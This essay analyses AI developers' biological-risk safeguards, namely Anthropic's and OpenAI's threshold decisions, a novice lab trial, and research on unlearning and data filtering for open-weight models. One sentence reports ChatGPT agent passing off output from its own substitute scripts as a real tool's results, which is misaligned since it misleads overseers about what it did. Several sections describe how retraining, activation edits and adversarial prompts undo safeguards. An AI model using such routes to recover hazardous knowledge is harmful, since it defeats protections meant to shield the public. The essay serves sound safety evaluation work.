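Anthropic didn't apply its lines mechanically. It assigned Opus 4 to ASL-3 even though the model was under the "acceptable" line in the planning trial, and Sonnet 4 to ASL-2 even though it was above the rule-out line on both virology tasks. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7, which was already public, seems to have mattered more. Sonnet 3.7's uplift in the planning trial was 1.53×. Sonnet 4 was close to that, and Opus 4 was well above it. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested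 before.

### The protections and the condition for removing them

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of real-time classifiers for a narrow range of harmful biology. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

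Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks rather than single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The experts it consulted thought that most of the danger lay in long projects, for which an attacker would need help repeatedly. The company also ran slower monitoring after the event, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and planned to patch new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

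More than 100 new security controls protected the weights. For example, employees needed a colleague's approval to access them, and Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at the limited rate. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with standing access to the weights.

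According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. This condition depends only on the model's capability, so it would not have been met even if the classifiers had blocked every attack for a year. Anthropic attached no score or date to the condition and said only that it "may" act if the condition was met.

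I think Anthropic's policy left the company less choice than it implied when it presented the decision as caution beyond what it knew to be necessary. Under the policy described in the announcement, the company must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 met the second condition, and the policy had already put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the lighter protections.

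### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called it the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

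The test results were also mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, a helpful-only version did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, which had all beaten the human average. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. In another SecureBio test, it could not install a biology design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

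Seven outside experts each used the helpful-only version for three to five hours. They saw the most potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and wrong details in the model's answers could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these obstacles.

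OpenAI reasoned differently from Anthropic, which had seen a clear jump from one model to the next and could not tell how far it went. OpenAI saw a small improvement on models that were already "on the cusp" of High, and argued that a series of such improvements could carry a model over the threshold without any one of them looking important. Anthropic describes the same danger, which it calls "frog-boiling", in its system card when explaining why it gives little weight to a creative-biology test that compares each model with the last.

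The decision won praise and some criticism. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommends that other developers also rate models High before they have definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, says OpenAI should have stated whether it had put in place the security controls required for a High model. Without that statement, outsiders could see that OpenAI restricted what users could ask, but not whether the model's weights had matching protection.

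### Who should have to prove what

Anthropic restricted Opus 4 and OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent because neither company had shown its model to be safe. Under the opposite rule, a developer would restrict a model only after someone had shown it to be dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions only when, as with these two models, it is uncertain whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

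A simple comparison of costs brings out what each rule assumes. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, $L$ the expected harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the restriction. The restriction is worthwhile when

$$qL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

If $L$ is 100 times $C$, a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold is enough to justify restricting it. A developer who waits until $q$ reaches 95% is acting as though the harm prevented would barely exceed the burden of the restriction. That is hard to believe when the harm is a pandemic weapon and the restriction is a filter that blocks a narrow range of biology.

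The right burden of proof depends on the restriction as well as the model. Withholding a model altogether deprives everyone of its benefits, so $C$ is much larger and the developer needs better evidence of danger. $L$ shrinks if the filter is easy to get around, or if an attacker could do as well with an unprotected model from someone else.

The time evaluation takes also supports the precautionary rule, because Anthropic found that determining a model's status took longer as models approached the threshold. If it had waited for proof of danger, the public would have had the less protected model in the meantime. A developer can switch off an unnecessary classifier in a day, but it can't recover stolen weights or take back a protocol that someone has already learned.

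The first of two good objections is that $L$ is a guess, and a large enough guess will justify any restriction on any model. So the precautionary rule needs some evidence about $q$ before it applies. Anthropic had such evidence for Opus 4 in the virology scores and the testers' reports, and its release of Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 shows that it did not restrict everything it was unsure about.

The other objection is harder to answer. Because test results are only lower bounds, a developer who insisted on proof of safety could never lift a restriction. In practice, developers accept weaker evidence, which is that the model fails tests a dangerous model should pass. But as models improve, they pass more of these tests whether or not they could help a novice, so the tests become less useful for showing that a model is safe. Unless someone designs harder tests, a precautionary restriction becomes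 permanent by default.

This makes it important to know whether the tests measure the danger at all. Ho and Berg (2025) raised that question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, weeks after Opus 4's release. Anthropic had conceded in its system card that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translated into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge. A model can do well on every written question and still be little help with practical lab problems, such as cells that keep dying.

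I think the precautionary rule was right for the classifiers on Opus 4, which imposed little burden and were easy to reverse. But a developer that relies on the rule should also say what result would satisfy it, which Anthropic did not do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

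The work imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. After practising with pipettes, participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and produce the virus. They also had to measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

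The available models included Opus 4 and others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial comes close to a pre-mitigation test of the generation of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

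Other results suggested a benefit. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The gap was largest in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The cell-culture gap was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

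The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. The estimated uplift for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32 times.

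Participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often produced wrong DNA sequences or suggested the wrong reagents. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

The trial doesn't show that the restrictions on Opus 4 were necessary. The main result was slightly in the wrong direction, and the later estimate is compatible with no effect or a small hindrance. Even if the true uplift is 1.4, nobody has established that this is "significant" help with a weapon.

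It also gives some support to the case for lifting the restrictions on Opus 4. Anthropic derived its 2.8× line from its analysis of real threats and applied a similar figure to the planning trial to be conservative. The upper limits that Hong and colleagues report for the core sequence and for a typical task are all below 2.8×. One could reasonably argue that the model's uplift in a real laboratory was within the range that Anthropic called acceptable.

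I don't think the argument succeeds, because the trial covered only some of the steps in making a weapon. It left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Opus 4 had shown its 2.53× uplift in planning, which the trial did not test. A model that helps at several stages can raise the overall chance of success by more than it does at any one stage, although the estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence does not suggest that this happened within the trial.

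The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

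Averages are a poor guide here because the person to worry about is the resourceful novice OpenAI's experts described, who may be much better at using a model than a typical student with four hours of training. The researchers say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Even a clear result would have arrived late, because Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4, when developers already had newer models to decide about. A large trial of a model can hardly finish before the model's successor appears. A developer that required such a trial before lifting a restriction would usually be lifting it from an old model, and would have to argue separately that the result applied to the new one.

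### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

By the time it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a CB-1 model meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon and much more capable attackers.

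In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users and Claude Fable 5 to the public. The system card for both, *Claude Fable 5*, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross CB-2. It calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The wording of the threshold helps explain how both statements could be true. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company terms, describes how Anthropic had changed the wording by the time of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. The older text covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer text, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.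 Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model can help a well-resourced team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, and the June finding would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

Anthropic also seems to have placed the burden of proof differently in the two cases. In 2025 it applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold. In 2026 it recorded the CB-2 threshold as not crossed despite serious doubts. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap* argues that missing evidence biases such findings towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push developers towards caution instead. The practical difference may be smaller than the labels suggest, because the same article notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds. If Anthropic applies protections whether or not it finds a threshold crossed, a finding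 of "not crossed" is not a reason to remove them.

The evidence for these judgements still came largely from trials done on paper. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology planning trial in which average scores rose from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with the best version of Mythos Preview. The ratio, about 2.5, is almost the same as for Opus 4. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and the ratio alone would not show how much the models had improved in a year. The number of critical errors was more informative. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

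Anthropic's judgements later in the year followed the June pattern. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2, and NeuralTrust reports that it kept the ASL-3 protections already in use for Opus 4.8. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, says that conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, two models earlier in the releases they examined.

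OpenAI also continued to apply its precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card rates the reasoning version of that model High in biology, the same rating as ChatGPT agent. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, which extended to free users, rates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High. The safeguards that come with a High rating in biology therefore remain on a model that anyone can use.

In these decisions about models more capable than Opus 4, neither company removed the biology protections, although Anthropic has since changed what Fable 5's biology filters block. The decisions cover only two developers, so they cannot show that nobody has removed such protections from a comparable model. They also don't settle whether Opus 4 itself ever met Anthropic's condition for removal, since finding CB-1 capabilities in a later model doesn't show whether an earlier, weaker one has them.

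## Open-weight models whose dangerous knowledge was removed

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 were easy to reverse, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Publication permanently lifts almost every restriction, leaving only the safeguards the developer built into the weights.

Because a little fine-tuning undoes refusal training, researchers have tried to produce models that lack the dangerous knowledge, by unlearning or by filtering the training data. Either method can bring a test score close to chance. Before releasing a model, the developer needs to know how far the score rises back when someone modifies it.

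### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first edition cost more than $200,000 to write and had 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes an edition with 3,668 questions. Bowen and colleagues used the chemistry questions to compare chat models.

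Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the published questions cover neighbouring knowledge, such as the components of a cyberattack or the research that precedes work on a dangerous virus. To check that this was a fair substitute, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. In their view, a low score means that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

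The unlearning method CUT works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. CUT needs a "forget" set of texts on the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of harmless ones. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers that the test questions were based on, and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia.

The method begins by finding a direction that leads away from expertise. The researchers give the original model two prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at some hazardous subject and the other that it is an expert. They record the activations at one layer and subtract:

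$$h = M_0(\text{novice}) - M_0(\text{expert})$$

Here $M_0$ stands for the activations of the original model. The researchers then train a copy, with activations $M$, on both sets of texts. On a hazardous text $x_f$, the training pushes the copy's activations towards the original ones shifted by some multiple $c$ of $h$. On a harmless text $x_r$, it holds them near their original values. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

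$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the unlearning.

Li and colleagues applied the method to two open-weight models. A model that guessed every answer would score about 25% on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
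| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Its scores on college biology and computer science held up.

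The knowledge also seemed hard to recover. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak that had broken the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version, even after 2,500 steps. However, the researchers tried the jailbreak on just one question from each subject.

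They also reported that the method did not stop people from retraining an open-weight model to restore the knowledge. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. The low scores therefore did not show that the weights were safe to publish.

### How much knowledge retraining recovered

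If an unlearned model starts answering correctly after retraining, the knowledge may have remained in the weights, or the model may have learned it again during retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

One test of unlearning used sets of independent facts, such as the years in which various 20th-century events took place. Researchers made a model unlearn a whole set, retrained it on four-fifths of the facts, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model's accuracy recovers on the facts left out of retraining, the information must have survived the unlearning.

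Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each set. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, the name under which later studies test Li and colleagues' approach. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

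For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. On the set of dates, the researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on harmless material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 65%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which restores about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing, still far too much to consider the knowledge removed.

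Unlearning worked better on one set of facts. Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then had it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Recently taught facts may be easier to erase, so a developer who tests unlearning on such facts could overestimate how well it works on knowledge the model learned in its main training.

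The experiment can show that unlearning failed but can't prove that it succeeded, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on other facts would not expose it. The design also suits separate facts better than skills. The ability to write code, for example, is hard to divide into independent pieces so that the model can be taught four-fifths of them.

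Much smaller interventions can also restore the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested unlearned models with small-scale retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an RMU model that regained most of its hazardous capability after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Another attack changed only the model's activations, not its weights, and raised the WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) concluded that even defences built specifically to resist such changes "can be easily undone".

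Most results from 2026 suggest that dangerous knowledge can be recovered after unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. *REBEL* (2026) shows that adversarial prompts can extract the answers from some unlearned models with near-chance WMDP scores, without retraining.

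Researchers have made some progress on unlearning that survives retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard unlearning method with a hardened version on Zephyr-7B. Retraining on 60 samples raised the standard version's score on WMDP biology from 26% to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. The hardened version reached only 36%. But someone who has the weights can retrain on far more than 60 samples.

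A model can score near chance without any change to its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr's activations while the model runs. Zephyr's score on WMDP cybersecurity falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, almost as far as with Li and colleagues' method. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run them without the redirection and get the original model. The two low scores alone don't show which method altered the weights.

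Some researchers deliberately leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when a hidden marker precedes its reply, and to refuse otherwise. A company that hosts the model can control who gets the marker. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can insert the marker, so the method is suitable for trusted access but not for open release.

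### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtered data. They estimated that even their most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to the total compute. Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering as impractical because a developer would have to search an enormous body of text and then retrain the model. The estimate answers only their objection about the search.

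The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of text the models saw.

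The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test collection, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test. The researchers accepted this because they preferred losing useful text to missing something dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that someone can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. Three language models answered 405 of the questions correctly when they saw only the answer options. The team therefore also scored its models on the remaining 868 questions, and on a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

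| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions that are harder to guess | Answers judged separately | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 45% |

The filtered models score at about chance on the version whose answers are hardest to guess, so their 40% on the full set probably reflects skill at multiple-choice tests more than leftover knowledge of biology.

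Li and colleagues' unlearned Zephyr model scored 29% in biology, well below what a model can get by exploiting the wording of the answers. The comparison is rough because the editions and models differ, but a model that had only lost its knowledge should have done better. The unlearning seems to have disrupted the model whenever hazardous biology came up, which would also explain the gibberish. The low score therefore may not mean that the model lost the knowledge.

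O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. They were the most resistant in every comparison except one, which involved manipulating activations on multiple-choice questions.

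The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might fine-tune a model on its own documents. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. A user could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, while restoring the filtered knowledge requires a large amount of relevant text.

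The attack nevertheless took only about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the greater obstacle, because assembling a dataset on truly dangerous work would take expertise and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. That would deter a novice more than a state programme. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm it would enable.

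Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into toxic answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. An attempt to go further by teaching the filtered models false biology failed. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

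A later study by Rathi and Radford, cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), supports the main finding, though in small models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It found that undoing a filter takes far more computing than undoing a later safeguard, and that filtering lowers performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Developers already filter the training data of specialised biological models. For example, Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to the 2026 paper, it was still unknown whether that protection survives retraining.

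In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They trained a model on filtered text and periodically pushed it away from the unwanted subject during the same run. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If this holds for larger models, the shortage of good material would be a more serious barrier to attackers.

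### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A web search tool could have the same effect.

The researchers argue that a model adds little for someone who can find the right passage, since that person could read it without the model. This is a fair point about facts, but it is weaker when applied to understanding. A novice may find a technical paper and not know how to apply it, and language models are good at explaining papers to novices. A low score on questions asked without the passage does not measure that kind of help.

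Adding circuit breaking made filtered models resist answering the biology questions even when the prompt included the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

This weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its model. The company could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. It could withdraw that access at any time, which it cannot do with published weights.

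### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could before release. They criticise earlier open-weight releases for relying on tests of how often the released model refuses, since attackers can change the model. OpenAI instead relied on the model's score after retraining it for harm, and says the result contributed to its decision to release.

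The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, data on harmful tasks and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning tools to train gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to do biology with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

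The released model scored zero on a biology test because it always refused to give the long written answers required about the stages of making a biological weapon. After retraining, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so the released version's score would have been useless as a measure of capability. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the obstacle.

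OpenAI compared the biology version with three open-weight models from other developers and with a helpful-only version of o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below its High threshold.

| Comparison | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
| --- | --- |
| o3, OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3, tests by SecureBio | About the same on average |
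| DeepSeek R1-0528, tests by SecureBio | About 3–5 points better |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, OpenAI's four tests | Generally the best, but often by a small margin or within the error |

Retraining improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero unless they received hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor general habits, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

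The study also reports a discouraging result for partial filtering. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter aimed to remove almost every relevant document, because a model can still learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data is weak evidence of what the model knows. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

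### Objections to the gpt-oss test

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing work among several agents. They did not continue the model's pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, the most obvious way to undo a filter. They thought the o4-mini comparison suggested that attackers would gain little from extra biology text, but they listed the possibility of a larger gain among the study's limitations.

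Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, so the retrained model's score was probably a fair estimate of the danger at release. It is a weaker estimate for later years, because someone in 2028 can retrain the same weights with better methods and cheaper computing. OpenAI therefore needed some margin between that score and the dangerous level.

The margin in biology seems to have been thin. OpenAI had said that the models before ChatGPT agent, which included o3, were "on the cusp" of High. A retrained model that roughly matches o3 on outside tests is therefore also close to High, even if it falls below it. A small margin might be acceptable for a service that OpenAI could later withdraw or restrict, but it is harder to accept in a permanent release.

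When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it retrained gpt-oss for harm but tested the others as released, working around their refusals. Retraining the others too would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's contribution. Some of the margins of error were also several points wide, so the scores could have been too high or too low.

The more serious difficulty is that comparing a model with what is already public measures only the added risk. Added risk is worth measuring, because withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally good one. A similar comparison with weaker models later featured in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. But if every developer may release a model that beats the best existing one by three points, the best public model will be 30 points better after ten releases, even though no single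 developer has made a large difference. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's check on absolute risk was the comparison with o3 and the High threshold, so the thin margin there matters more than the small gaps between open-weight models.

OpenAI based its decision on the right score. The cyber results comfortably supported release, but the biology results gave weaker support. They showed that OpenAI's best effort in 2025 did not make the model clearly more capable than o3. The margin was small, though, so better efforts later might.

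### Which changes a score has to survive

A low score supports lifting a restriction only as far as it survives the changes that a user could then make. Let $A$ be the set of changes available to the people whom the restriction was meant to stop, and let $S(a)$ be the model's score after change $a$. The score to compare with the threshold is the highest they could reach:

$$S^* = \max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

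Testers can try only some of the changes in $A$, so their highest result is a lower bound on $S^*$.

A safeguard that is adequate for one kind of release can be worthless for another, because the release determines what is in $A$. If a company hosts the model and does not allow fine-tuning, $A$ contains only prompts, including any information users put in them. Unlearning can be useful in this case, as Li and colleagues intended, if it also withstands adversarial prompts. If customers can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, $A$ also includes retraining, but the company can inspect the data and stop the job. If the weights are public, $A$ includes any change that someone has the resources to make, now or later, and no one monitors those changes.

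The results for RMU would not justify openly releasing a model on the basis of a near-chance WMDP score, because $A$ includes cheap retraining, which brings the score back up. Strict filtering does better, and could support publishing a model if the main worry is a novice who cannot assemble good training text. It gives little assurance against a well-funded team, or against anyone who can supply the missing papers and only needs help understanding them.

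A company can also use retraining tests to learn about a model it never intends to publish. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. If determined retraining barely raises a model's low score, that score is less likely to be the result of refusals or weak prompting. The company then has some reason to think that a thief would gain little from the weights.

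So far, the best public evidence for lasting removal comes from models much weaker than the ones that worry developers. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and trained too briefly to compete even with other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level. A developer that wanted to rely on filtering to justify publishing such a model would have to repeat the retraining tests on it, because the existing results cannot show how well filtering works in a model better able to infer what it was never taught.

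## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it after release. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, because the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. The model became available again on 1 July. The company and the government disagreed about how much weight to give one known way around the safeguards, given what weaker models could already do.

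### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. *Anthropic's latest AI model could let hackers carry out attacks faster* (Lyngaas, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among the partners. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*, Anthropic later opened the programme to 150 more partners and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

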